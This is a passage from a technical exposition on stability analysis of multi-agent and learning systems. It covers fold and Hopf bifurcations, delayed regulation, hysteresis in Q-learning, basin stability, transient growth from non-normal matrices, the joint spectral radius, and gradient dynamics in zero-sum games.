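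The linear test cannot determine whether either outcome is stable, because each has one negative eigenvalue and one equal to zero. Huang and Vishnoi instead prove stability by examining how skill changes along the edges of the state space, and locate the basins by following the saddle's stable manifold across the whole square.

They describe the model as stylized and have not calibrated it to data on real people. When they added random noise to how people adjust delegation, the simulated outcomes still switched sharply near the same curve. But this noise is proportional to p(1 − p), so it fades as a person approaches either outcome. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether constant noise could eventually move someone from one outcome to the other.

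### Folds and Hopf bifurcations

Changing a parameter, such as how strongly agents react to one another, can also shrink a basin or make it vanish. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's fixed points or cycles as a parameter passes a critical value.

In a fold, a stable fixed point and a saddle approach each other, merge and disappear. The simplest example is dx/dt = x² − m, which has a stable point at −√m and an unstable one at √m. The stable point has eigenvalue −2√m and lies 2√m from the edge of its basin. As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the rate of return and the distance both fall from 2 to 0.2. An eigenvalue close to zero can therefore be a useful warning that a fold is near, but an eigenvalue well below zero does not guarantee a wide basin. In the cubic example, it stays at −1 however narrow the basin becomes.

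In a Hopf bifurcation, the fixed point survives but a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the stability boundary, and the state begins to circle the fixed point. Near the bifurcation, the distance r between them changes according to dr/dt = μr + cr³. The eigenvalues are μ ± iω, where ω is the speed of circling, so they don't depend on c. Yet the sign of c determines what happens on both sides of the boundary:

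| | c = −1 (supercritical) | c = +1 (subcritical) |
|---|---|---|
| μ = −0.01 | Every disturbance dies out | Only disturbances below 0.1 die out |
| μ = +0.01 | A steady oscillation of size 0.1 develops | Oscillations grow until some other effect stops them |

In the supercritical case, the oscillation grows smoothly from zero as μ rises, so a collective that drifts slightly past the boundary behaves almost as before. In the subcritical case, the basin shrinks to nothing as μ rises to zero, and the state then jumps. If a −r⁵ term limits the growth, the jump ends at an oscillation of size about 1. Once started, this oscillation persists until μ falls below −0.25.

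An analyst can tell the two cases apart by calculating the first Lyapunov coefficient, which combines the second and third derivatives of the rules at the fixed point. The bifurcation is supercritical if the coefficient is negative and subcritical if it is positive. In discrete rounds, the same distinction applies when a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches an absolute value of one.

### An institution that responds late

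Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, derives both the boundary and the type of bifurcation for a population under a slow regulator. A share x of the agents behave in a "radical" way, which earns them an advantage a but risks a punishment of cost C. The institution punishes with probability p(x), which increases with x, but it responds to the share as it was Δ time units ago:

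dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

At the equilibrium, x*, the expected punishment equals the advantage, so p(x*) = a/C. A small deviation u from x* follows du/dt = −b u(t − Δ), where b = Cx*(1 − x*)p′(x*) and p′ is the slope of the response. Without delay, deviations shrink at rate b, so the equilibrium is always stable. With delay, the correction is out of date when it arrives. If it arrives a quarter of a cycle late, it neither damps an oscillation nor enlarges it, which happens at the critical delay

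Δ_c = π/(2b).

Itkin's main example uses a sigmoid (S-shaped) response with sharpness k = 10 that reaches one half at x = 0.72. With a = 2 and C = 7, the equilibrium is about 0.63 and the critical delay is 0.47. Doubling the sharpness cuts the critical delay to about 0.25. A stronger response increases b, which makes the population look more stable in an analysis that leaves out delay, but it also reduces the delay the population can tolerate.

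Itkin proves that the bifurcation at Δ_c is supercritical for every sigmoid response that has such an equilibrium. The proof expands the equation to third order around x*, reduces it to the circling motion described above, and shows that the first Lyapunov coefficient is negative. A population whose institution is slightly too slow therefore begins with small oscillations.

The proof does not extend to other response curves, and for some of them the conclusion is false. The critical delay depends only on the slope of the response at x*, while the type of bifurcation also depends on its second and third derivatives. For example, with a = 4 and C = 8, the sigmoid with k = 2 centred on 0.5 and the cubic p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5(x − 0.5) + (x − 0.5)³ both have their equilibrium at 0.5, a slope of 0.5 there, and a critical delay of 1.57. The same reduction gives a negative coefficient for the sigmoid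 and a positive one for the cubic. The sigmoid flattens away from the equilibrium, but the cubic steepens, so larger oscillations provoke stronger corrections that arrive just as late. An institution with the cubic response would not have small oscillations as a warning.

The proof is also local and assumes that all agents mix evenly. It does not rule out other, larger oscillations, or show how large the oscillations become when the delay is well above the critical value. To test the mechanism in a more complex setting, Itkin simulated 240 agents on a network of six communities, with 50 runs per condition. A run counted as "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40% at any time in its second half.

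Memoryless agents, which reacted only to the current alarm, were stable in every run with no delay and in 90% of runs with a delay of two steps. With a delay of three steps, 62% of runs were runaway, and with eight steps, 96% were. Itkin also tested Q-learning agents, which estimate the reward from each action and update those estimates from experience. Their runaway rate rose from 10% with no delay to 66% with a delay of 20 steps. No runs with fixed-behaviour agents were runaway, because these agents don't respond to the institution.

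Itkin considers these results consistent with a supercritical bifurcation, because the average radical share in the second half of runaway runs never exceeded 30%. This is weak evidence, since a share is always bounded and a subcritical jump to a large oscillation could produce the same averages. The sharp change between delays of two and three steps does not settle the question either, because the simulation has no delays in between.

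### Hysteresis in Q-learning

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on a parameter's past values as well as its current one. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analyses it in a smooth version of Q-learning, where an exploration rate δ controls how often agents choose actions that seem worse. At zero they always choose the action that seems best, and at very high rates they choose almost at random.

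One of their games is a Stag Hunt between two agents. If both hunt the stag, each gets 3, and if both hunt hares, each gets 1.5. An agent that hunts the stag alone gets 0, while the other gets 2. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the other agent does so with a probability above 0.6. When both agents explore at the same rate, the probability x that each hunts the stag at equilibrium satisfies

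ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2.5(x − 0.6)/δ.

For low δ this equation has three solutions: a stable one with x near 1, a stable one with x near 0, and a saddle between them. As δ rises, the saddle and the upper stable solution approach each other, and they merge in a fold at δ ≈ 0.363. If a pair starts with the stag and the exploration rate slowly rises past the fold and then falls, the probability of hunting the stag is very different on the way back:

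| Exploration rate | While rising | While falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.36 | 85% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 3% |

In Leonardos and Piliouras's simulation, the agents start near the stag equilibrium, explore more and then gradually stop exploring. They end up hunting hares, which halves their payoffs. Slowly raising exploration again does not help, because the lower solution exists at every exploration rate and always stays below one half. The temporary change has caused a permanent loss, which is tipping in the strict sense. A brief enough rise in exploration might end before the agents have moved far, but in other systems a fast change can cause tipping that a slow one would not.

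A linear analysis at each exploration rate would have given some warning, because the upper solution's eigenvalue approaches zero at the fold. But it could not have shown where the pair would go next, or that lowering the exploration rate would not bring the pair back.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the loss from exploration can be arbitrarily large. In one family of games, each agent's payoff is 2M if the agents never explore much and 2 if they do, where M can be any large number. Exploration can also move agents from a poor convention to a much better one. When the agents' interests conflict, as in the Battle of the Sexes, the outcome depends on how much each agent explores and when.

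### When are disturbances small enough?

A disturbance is small only in relation to the basin of the stable state. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) defines the stability threshold as the shortest distance from a stable state to the edge of its basin. No single disturbance below this threshold can tip the system, whatever its direction. In the cubic example the threshold is 1 for a = 1 and 0.1 for a = 100, so a disturbance of 0.5 is small in the first case and large in the second. An analyst can fairly assume that real disturbances are small after showing that the threshold exceeds the largest plausible one. The threshold is hard to find in a large collective, but a Lyapunov function can sometimes be used to prove a lower bound on it.

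Disturbances must also be far enough apart in time. Suppose a = 100 and each disturbance adds 0.06 to x. If they arrive three time units apart, x is almost back to zero before the next one. If they arrive 0.1 time units apart, x has fallen only to 0.056 when the second one arrives and raises it to 0.116, past the tipping point.

Continuous random noise has no largest value, so it will eventually push the state out of the basin, but the wait can be very long. If the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation σ per unit of time, Kramers' formula from statistical physics gives an average wait of about 2.2 × exp(1/(2aσ²)). For a = 100, this is roughly 600 time units when σ = 0.03 and roughly 600,000 when σ = 0.02. An analyst who can rule out large shocks can reasonably treat the noise as small if this wait is much longer than the period of interest, although a modest error in estimating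 σ can reverse that judgement.

In a collective, it also matters whether disturbances hit the agents independently. Take 100 agents from the earlier example with two conventions, where everyone follows the average preference. If each agent's preference reverses independently with probability 0.3, the collective almost always recovers, because the chance that more than half of them reverse is less than 1 in 100,000. If all the agents run on the same model and a single fault reverses them all with probability 0.3, the collective tips to the other convention 30% of the time, even though each agent's risk is the same. In both cases, the agents go back to following the average after the disturbance. A committed minority that never does so can tip a collective even if it makes up far less than half of the members.

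When large disturbances are possible but rare, analysts can estimate basin stability, which *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) defines as the probability that a system returns to a given stable state after a disturbance. They simulate many random disturbances and count how often the system returns. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) extends this to disturbances that hit several parts of a network at once.

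Basin stability depends on which disturbances the analyst assumes, and *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, 2016) includes this assumption in the definition. If disturbances in the cubic example are equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, basin stability is 100% for a = 1 and 20% for a = 100. If they lie between −0.05 and 0.05, it is 100% for both. The stability threshold is the safer measure when an opponent chooses the disturbance. Even when basin stability is high, the opponent can push in the direction where the edge of the basin is closest, including one that random sampling would almost never find.

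Neither measure accounts for what happens before the system returns. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) therefore counts only disturbances from which the system recovers acceptably, for instance within a time limit or without leaving a permitted region. The paper found this stricter count a more intuitive measure of stability in a model of the global carbon cycle, because a return that takes too long may be of little use.

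## What if the horizon is short or the couplings change?

A deviation can stay inside the basin of attraction and still grow for many rounds before it dies out. The spectral radius gives only the long-run growth factor, so it does not show this transient growth. It also describes a single matrix, while the couplings in a real collective may change from one round to the next.

### Growth before decay

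Suppose two agents each carry 90% of their own deviation into the next round. Agent 1 also reacts to agent 2's deviation with a coupling of 5, while agent 2 ignores agent 1. The matrix has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), and its spectral radius is 0.9. If only agent 2 starts off, by one unit, agent 1 is off by 5 units after one round, 9 after two and 12.15 after three. After t rounds, agent 1's deviation is 5t × 0.9^(t−1), which peaks at about 19.4 in rounds 9 and 10 and does not fall below one unit until round 55. A disturbance that starts in agent 1 shrinks by 10% each round.

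For a short horizon, the useful number is the norm of the matrix's t-th power, which is the largest factor by which any deviation can grow in t rounds. Here it is 19.4 after 10 rounds and 0.015 after 100, so whether the collective looks dangerous or safe depends on when someone checks it.

A steady push has a larger effect than a single disturbance. If something moves agent 2 by one extra unit every round, agent 2 settles 10 units from its original equilibrium and agent 1 settles 500 units from its own.

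This is consistent with the contraction proof for gain matrices, which divides each agent's distance by a weight. With weights of 100 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, the weighted distance falls by at least 5% every round. But agent 1's 19 units count as only 0.19 in that distance, so the result is of little use to anyone who depends on agent 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulate a group of learners that is below their threshold but still moves away from equilibrium at first. They suggest that finer measures, such as pseudospectra, may describe short horizons better.

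### Non-normal matrices and pseudospectra

A real matrix A is normal if AAᵀ = AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. All symmetric matrices are normal. A normal matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and it can't stretch any deviation by a factor greater than its spectral radius in one round. So if the spectral radius is below one, transient growth requires a non-normal matrix.

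The growth occurs because a small deviation can be the sum of two large ones that almost cancel. Suppose agent 2 carries over 80% of its deviation each round instead of 90%. The eigenvectors are then (1, 0), which shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per round, and (−50, 1), which shrinks by a factor of 0.8, and they point in nearly opposite directions. A one-unit deviation in agent 2 is 50 times the first eigenvector plus the second, so agent 1's deviation starts as the sum of 50 and −50. Both parts shrink every round, but the negative part shrinks faster, so they no longer cancel, and agent 1 is 13.5 units off by round 6.

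The ε-pseudospectrum of a matrix is the set of numbers that can become eigenvalues if the matrix changes by at most ε. For a normal matrix it extends only ε beyond the eigenvalues, but for a non-normal one it can extend much further. In the original example, if agent 2 starts to react to agent 1 with coupling δ, the eigenvalues become 0.9 ± √(5δ), so δ = 0.002 is enough to reach the stability boundary. A normal matrix with the same spectral radius would need a change of 0.1.

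Pseudospectra also give a lower bound on transient growth. A coupling of δ = 0.008 moves one eigenvalue to 1.1, which is 0.1 beyond the stability boundary. Some disturbance in the original system must therefore grow by a factor of at least 0.1/0.008 = 12.5. The actual maximum is 19.4. *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) applies the continuous-time version of this bound to fluid flows, where the actual growth is about 1.4 times the bound.

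### Chains of influence

Influence that runs mostly one way makes a matrix non-normal. For example, ten agents might form a chain of command in which each reacts to the agent above it with a coupling of 1.5 and carries over none of its own deviation. The spectral radius is zero, the lowest possible, yet if the top agent is one unit off, the bottom agent is about 38 units off nine rounds later. The deviation then vanishes, since no agent reacts to the last one. If the top agent reacted to the bottom one with a coupling of only 0.027, the deviation would return slightly larger each time and the collective would be unstable. Braking can grow in a similar way as it passes down a line of cars.

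One-way influence alone does not make a network non-normal. *Efficient Communication over Complex Dynamical Networks* (2019) points out that a directed ring is always normal. If ten agents in a ring each react only to the next one with a coupling of 0.9, every deviation shrinks by exactly 10% per round. The chain differs because it has a top and a bottom.

Real networks often have such a hierarchy. Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti (2018), in *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks*, measured non-normality in food webs, e-mail networks, citation networks and others. Their main score runs from zero for a normal matrix to one for a matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. Citations of a 1967 paper by Stanley Milgram score 1.00 and links among US election blogs in 2004 score 0.98, while Chicago's road network, which has almost no hierarchy, scores 0.19. The score rises with the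 imbalance between links running down and up the best-fitting hierarchy.

These scores describe the pattern of links, so they do not establish that disturbances grow. A ten-agent chain with couplings of 0.1 also scores one, but a deviation at the top shrinks tenfold at every step. Asllani and his coauthors also report that every network in their table has a positive numerical abscissa, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix's symmetric part. A positive value means that some disturbances grow at first when the matrix itself drives the dynamics. But any network without self-links has this property, even a symmetric one. An analyst needs to know the coupling strengths and the agents' own damping as well as the hierarchy.

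### How a stable pipe becomes turbulent

Transient growth matters most when it carries a deviation past a tipping point. Suppose agent 1 in the first example follows its linear rule until its deviation reaches 10 units, then switches to another stable state. A deviation of 0.52 units in agent 2 is enough to cause that switch. An analyst who knows only that agent 1 tolerates 10 units would badly overestimate the collective's resilience.

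The best-studied case is in fluid mechanics, where smooth flow through a pipe passes the eigenvalue test but in practice becomes turbulent at high speeds. The Reynolds number, R, rises with a flow's speed and width and falls with its viscosity. According to Trefethen, Trefethen and Schmid (1999), in *Spectra and pseudospectra for pipe Poiseuille flow*, turbulence in the laboratory typically starts at around R = 2,000, although careful experimenters have kept the flow smooth at values more than fifty times higher. The paper's calculations for R = 10,000 show only decaying eigenmodes, but some disturbances still grow 85-fold before they die out.

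Flow between two flat plates also becomes turbulent at a lower R than the eigenvalue test predicts. The test predicts instability from R = 5,772, but experiments show turbulence from about 1,000. If one plate slides past the other, the test predicts stability at every R, but turbulence appears from about 350.

Linear growth alone does not produce turbulence, because in the linear equations every disturbance eventually decays. To show what else is needed, Trefethen and colleagues use a model with two variables:

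du/dt = Au + |u|Bu

The matrix A has rows (−1/R, 1) and (0, −2/R), so both eigenvalues are negative. The matrix B only turns the state and can't make it larger. A deviation in the second variable drives the first, which can grow to R/4 times the size of that deviation. The nonlinear term then turns part of this growth back into the second variable. If the amount returned is larger than the original deviation, the cycle repeats and the state never returns to zero.

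| R | Largest linear growth | Smallest starting deviation that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.3-fold | 0.00042 |
| 50 | 12.5-fold | 0.000053 |
| 100 | 25-fold | 0.0000066 |

Each doubling of R halves the eigenvalues and doubles the linear growth, but cuts the tolerable disturbance by a factor of eight. A 25-fold growth factor can therefore come with a basin that is more than 25 times narrower.

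The paper conjectured that the tolerable disturbance also shrinks faster than 1/R in real flows. Simulations later confirmed this for flow between plates. For pipes, the evidence was still unsettled in 1999, partly because experimenters measured disturbance size differently.

### Stable couplings in an unstable order

When couplings change, disturbances can keep growing even if each set of couplings is stable by itself. Take the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), in which agent 1 reacts strongly to agent 2, and its transpose, in which agent 2 reacts strongly to agent 1. Both have a spectral radius of 0.5. If the collective alternates between them, every two steps multiply the disturbance by their product, whose spectral radius is 4.49, so disturbances grow about 2.1-fold per step on average. Either matrix alone would cause brief growth and then decay, but each switch restarts the growth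 before the decay begins.

The joint spectral radius extends the ordinary spectral radius to a set of matrices. It is the largest long-run growth factor per step over all orders in which the matrices can be applied:

ρ = lim max ‖A_t ⋯ A_2 A_1‖^(1/t) as t → ∞,

where the maximum is over all sequences of t matrices from the set. The collective is stable under every possible order exactly when ρ is below one. For the alternating pair, ρ is 2.12. No order does worse than alternation, because neither matrix can stretch any deviation by more than 2.12 in one round.

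*The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) describes a simple way to approximate ρ for larger sets. The method computes every product of t matrices, for some length t. The largest norm among these products, raised to the power 1/t, is an upper bound on ρ, and the largest spectral radius, raised to the same power, is a lower bound. Longer products bring the bounds as close together as desired, but the number of products grows quickly with t. Even two matrices have more than a million products of length 20.

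Blondel and Tsitsiklis also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every finite set of matrices with rational entries, whether ρ is at most one, even if the sets are limited to two matrices. Their proof starts from a known undecidable problem about probabilistic automata, which are machines that move randomly between states as they read a string of letters. The problem is to determine whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold, λ. They represent each letter by a matrix and add one more matrix that restarts the machine and multiplies everything by 1/λ. If some string's acceptance probability exceeds λ, repeating that string with restarts produces unlimited growth; otherwise, all products stay bounded.

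*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) extends the result to two matrices with only positive entries. The result therefore holds even for collectives in which all influence is reinforcing.

Despite the theorem, the search can go on forever only when ρ equals one. If ρ is below one, the upper bound will eventually fall below one and prove stability. If ρ is above one, the lower bound will eventually identify an order that causes growth. But the theorem implies that no formula can give in advance how long to search for a destabilising order, so failing to find one never proves stability. Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether an algorithm could always decide if ρ is strictly below one, and *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) still described this as unknown.

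Better methods avoid listing every product. One option is to search for a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every matrix. Quadratic functions are the easiest to search, but the search can fail even when the system is stable. *Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares* (2007) obtains tighter bounds from more general polynomials. Ninite and Jungers (2026), in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates*, combine several quadratic functions and use a graph to specify which function must bound which after each switch. Their algorithm refines the graph only where that might improve the bound, and it can recognise some cases where the bound is exact.

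Ninite and Jungers tested the algorithm on 500 random systems, each with six matrices. In the most extreme case it took 10.5 seconds, compared with 2,165 seconds for a standard method. But these matrices had only two rows, and Ninite and Jungers have not proved that the algorithm always finishes. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a collective of hundreds of agents.

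### The same problem in continuous time

In continuous time, an analyst might freeze the couplings at each moment, check that every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and conclude that the system is stable. A standard counterexample goes back to Markus and Yamabe (1960), in *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems*. The system is dx/dt = A(t)x, where A(t) has rows

(−1 + 1.5cos²t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t)

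(−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5 sin²t).

At every moment the eigenvalues have real part −0.25, yet one solution is e^(t/2)(−cos t, sin t), which grows 148-fold in ten time units.

At each moment, the matrix amplifies deviations in one direction and damps them in the perpendicular direction. It also rotates deviations. If the matrix stays fixed, the rotation keeps moving a deviation out of the amplifying direction, and the deviation eventually decays. In the counterexample, the amplifying direction turns at the same speed as the deviation, so the deviation stays in that direction and keeps growing.

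*A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) gives a simpler example with both eigenvalues fixed at −1, but one of its couplings grows without limit. The counterexample above is more troubling because its couplings never exceed 1.75 in size.

A varying delay can also destabilise a system whose couplings never change. Louisell (2001), in *Delay Differential Systems with Time-Varying Delay*, constructs an equation that is stable for every fixed delay in a certain range but has an unbounded solution when the delay varies within that range. If the delay of the slow institution in Itkin's model fluctuated, checking each fixed delay separately would therefore not be enough to establish stability.

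### When changing couplings are harmless

Stability is again guaranteed if every matrix in the set shrinks distances under the same norm. Such a norm exists exactly when the joint spectral radius is below one. If each pair of agents influences each other equally, every matrix is symmetric, and the Euclidean norm works as long as all the spectral radii stay below some fixed number less than one. The collective is then stable whatever order the matrices are applied in.

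For other collectives, an analyst can build a single gain matrix from the largest value each coupling ever takes. If its spectral radius is below one, contraction holds in every round under the same weights. This extends the theorem of Mahrous and Di Pietro, who assume a fixed matrix, to couplings that vary within known limits. If the best responses themselves shift, any two runs still approach each other, but they may follow a moving target instead of settling.

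The largest-value test is conservative. If the coupling of 2 in the alternating pair is replaced with an unknown strength k, the test guarantees stability only for k below 0.5, although the pair is stable under every order up to k = 0.75.

Slow variation also helps. If the amplifying direction in the Markus–Yamabe example turns at speed ω instead of 1, an exact calculation in rotating coordinates shows that the system is stable for ω below 0.29 or above 1.71 and unstable in between. Very fast changes are safe in this example because the amplifying direction turns too quickly for the deviation to stay aligned with it.

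Few systems allow an exact calculation, but *The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024) provides a general bound. For each frozen matrix, it constructs a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx. P changes as the couplings vary, which can increase the function. The system remains stable if the couplings vary more slowly than one divided by the largest rate of change of P. In the rotating example, this bound guarantees stability for speeds below 0.16, a little over half the true limit.

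If the Lyapunov function does not depend on the couplings, they can safely vary at any speed. *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems* includes a system that is unstable about 7% of the time and still returns to zero, because the decay during stable periods outweighs any growth during unstable ones.

When couplings jump instead of drifting, a minimum dwell time can restore stability. This is the number of rounds for which the collective must keep one matrix before it switches to another. For the pair with couplings of 2, the long-run growth factor per switch falls as the wait increases:

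| Rounds between switches | Growth factor per switch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.004 |
| 5 | 0.63 |

Waiting at least five rounds before each switch is therefore enough, and four is just too few. Occasional early switches are acceptable if longer waits make up for them. For example, one switch after a single round, followed by two after five rounds each, leaves any deviation at no more than 83% of its original size.

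A marketplace operator could enforce such a rule by limiting how often it changes which sellers see each other's prices. It would first need to know the couplings, because the minimum time between changes depends on how much transient growth each coupling matrix allows.

### Agreement on a changing network

Changing couplings can also produce stability in some collectives that no single network would. Suppose each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with an average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. If everyone already agrees, nothing changes, so the spectral radius is exactly one, and the useful test is whether disagreement dies out.

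Suppose three agents average their opinions in pairs, the first two in odd rounds and the last two in even rounds. If either network were permanent, one agent would be isolated and the group would generally never agree. But when the networks alternate, the gap between the first agent and the other two shrinks to a quarter of its size every two rounds.

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved a general version in 2003 for agents that average their headings with those of their neighbours. The network may be disconnected in every round, as long as time can be divided into intervals of bounded length such that the links within each interval, taken together, connect all the agents. Moreau extended the result to one-way links in 2005. In that case, it is enough that at least one agent can influence all the others, directly or through other agents, within every time window of some fixed length.

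These theorems can allow the couplings to change in almost any order because averaging never widens the range of opinions. The gap between the highest and lowest opinion serves as a common Lyapunov function, and repeated connection ensures that it eventually shrinks. An agent that overreacts, for example by moving past its neighbour's opinion, can widen the range, and the theorems then no longer apply. The theorems also do not ensure that the opinion the agents agree on is accurate.

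### Conditions that change too fast

Changing conditions can also move the fixed point. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) shows that a system can tip because a parameter changes too quickly. This rate-induced tipping requires neither random noise nor a bifurcation. The fixed point would be stable if the parameter were held at any value along the way, but it moves too fast for the system to follow.

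The cubic equation from the previous section provides a simple example. Let the stable point m move at a constant speed v, and let the state x follow

dx/dt = −(x − m) + (x − m)³.

At every moment the eigenvalue is −1 and the basin extends one unit to either side of m. As m moves, the state lags behind it. The pull back towards m first strengthens with distance and then weakens, peaking at 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If m moves at a speed of 0.3, the state settles into a steady lag of 0.34. At 0.4, the speed exceeds the maximum pull, so the lag keeps growing until the state leaves the basin, unless m stops first.

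Ashwin and his coauthors also study a linear model in which the state tips once its lag exceeds a fixed radius. With the same rate of return and a radius of 1, the critical speed would be 1. That is more than twice the cubic system's true limit, because in the linear model the pull keeps strengthening all the way to the edge of the basin.

In a collective, m could be the prices that suit current costs, or the behaviour that a new rule rewards. Even if a regulator checks that the old equilibrium, the new one and every equilibrium between them are stable, a sudden transition could still leave the agents outside the new equilibrium's basin of attraction. A globally contracting collective can't tip in this way, because it has no basin boundary to cross.

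### Couplings that depend on the agents

So far the couplings have changed for outside reasons, but they may also depend on the agents' own states, as when people pay more attention to those who agree with them. If a coupling responds immediately to those states, it is part of the nonlinear rule. For example, the earlier rule 0.5x + x³ is a coupling of 0.5 + x² applied to x, and its basin ends where that coupling reaches one.

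If the couplings respond gradually, the joint state must include them. *Multiple Timescale Dynamics of Network Adaptation with Constraints* (2025) defines an adaptive network as one whose connection weights evolve together with the states of its nodes. N agents, each described by one number, have N(N − 1) weights between them, so the full Jacobian has N² rows. For 100 agents, that is 10,000 rows instead of 100. The local test applies to this larger matrix, not to the couplings measured at one moment.

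In networks of oscillators, adaptive couplings can change which behaviours are stable. Each oscillator moves through its own cycle and affects the timing of the others. *Deviations from global coupling in adaptive oscillator networks* (2026) compares fixed couplings with couplings that adapt to the oscillators' timing. With fixed couplings, the oscillators have one stable behaviour for any given spread of natural frequencies. Adaptation creates a range in which both synchrony and asynchrony are stable, so the outcome depends on where the network starts.

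Adaptive couplings can also preserve states that fixed couplings would not. *Stability of Phase-Locked States in Signed Kuramoto Networks* (2026) examines networks in which some couplings attract and others repel. States with two groups half a cycle apart are almost always unstable when the couplings are fixed, but can appear robust when they adapt. An analyst who treated the couplings as fixed would wrongly predict that these states will disappear.

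Agents' states can also determine which set of couplings applies. *Spectral Analysis of Dueling Q-Learning* (2026) treats a form of Q-learning as a switching system, whose matrix changes when a different action starts to look best. It uses the joint spectral radius to bound the worst-case rate of convergence. This bound covers every possible sequence of matrices, including many that the learner would never produce, so it may be far too pessimistic.

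Taking account of how the state selects the matrix could give a sharper answer, but the general problem remains hard. Blondel and Tsitsiklis consider systems with two matrices, where the sign of a weighted sum of the state variables determines which one applies. Even for these systems, no algorithm can always tell whether every trajectory stays bounded.

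## Does learning itself make a collective unstable?

When agents learn, the joint state must include what they learn, just as it must include couplings that adapt gradually. Linearizing this enlarged system can reveal instability caused by how the agents learn, even if the game they play is harmless.

Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, build such a system for two agents that learn by reinforcement, repeating actions that have been rewarded. Neither agent needs to know that it is playing a game. Each keeps a score for every action, and in each round the score loses a fraction α of its value and gains the action's latest reward. The agent chooses actions with higher scores more often, to a degree set by a sensitivity β. If the agents learn slowly compared with how often they play, each in effect responds to the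 other's average behaviour, and the joint state is the list of both agents' action probabilities.

### Gradient play in a zero-sum game

Suppose player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and player 1 pays player 2 the amount xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. In gradient play, both players repeatedly take a small step in the direction that improves their own payoff. With step size η and simultaneous moves,

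x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t).

The Jacobian has rows (1, −η) and (η, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1 ± iη. Their absolute value is √(1 + η²), which is above one for every step size η. With η = 0.1, deviations grow by about 0.5% per step and double every 139 steps.

In continuous time, the same game has eigenvalues ±i, which lie on the stability boundary, and the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Each discrete step moves along a tangent to that circle, so it always ends slightly outside it. Smaller steps slow this growth in distance but do not stop it. With η = 0.01, the distance doubles in about 13,900 steps.

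More generally, if the continuous-time eigenvalues are −a ± bi, gradient steps shrink a deviation only when

η < 2a/(a² + b²).

Here a measures damping and b measures rotation. The earlier monotone game with couplings of 3 and −3 has a = 1 and b = 3, which gives its step-size limit of 0.2. The game xy has no damping (a = 0), so no step size is small enough to make learning stable.

The order of moves also affects stability. If player 2 waits to see player 1's new x before moving, both eigenvalues have an absolute value of exactly one for any η below 2. The players then stay near the equilibrium without converging to it.

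### Optimistic and extragradient updates

Two small changes to the update rule make the same game stable. In the extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, then return to where they started and take the real step with those gradients. In the game xy, the eigenvalues become 1 − η² ± iη, whose absolute value is below one for every η between 0 and 1.

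Optimistic gradient play avoids the trial step by using memory. Each player replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which is a simple forecast of the next gradient. The joint state must include the previous round's x and y, so the Jacobian has four rows instead of two.

| Update rule | Growth factor per step at η = 0.1 | Effect on deviations |
|---|---|---|
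| Simultaneous gradient | 1.0050 | Double every 139 steps |
| Alternating gradient | 1 | Neither grow nor die out |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.9949 | Halve every 137 steps |
| Extragradient | 0.9950 | Halve every 139 steps |

As in the monotone game, the payoffs alone don't determine whether the players will settle.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists both methods among those that provably converge in zero-sum games. The guarantee does not cover every game. If both players receive xy instead, their interests coincide and the state (0, 0) is unstable along one direction. With η = 0.1, simultaneous gradient play multiplies a deviation along that direction by 1.1 per step, and extragradient multiplies it by 1.11.

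### Cycles and chaos in rock-paper-scissors

An unstable eigenvalue shows that the players leave the equilibrium, but not where they go. They may reach another equilibrium, enter a cycle or become chaotic. A chaotic trajectory stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating pattern, and separates exponentially from trajectories that start close to it.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in 2002 that learning can be chaotic even in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors. In the version that Sato and Crutchfield analyse, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives the players ε_X and ε_Y. The game is zero-sum if ε_X and ε_Y sum to zero. At the equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

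If the game is zero-sum and the players never forget, the learning equations conserve an energy-like quantity, as a frictionless pendulum does, so the players can't approach the equilibrium. Their motion is regular when the tie rewards are zero, but when the tie rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, some starting states lead to regular motion and others to chaos. The linear test can't distinguish the two cases because the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are purely imaginary in both.

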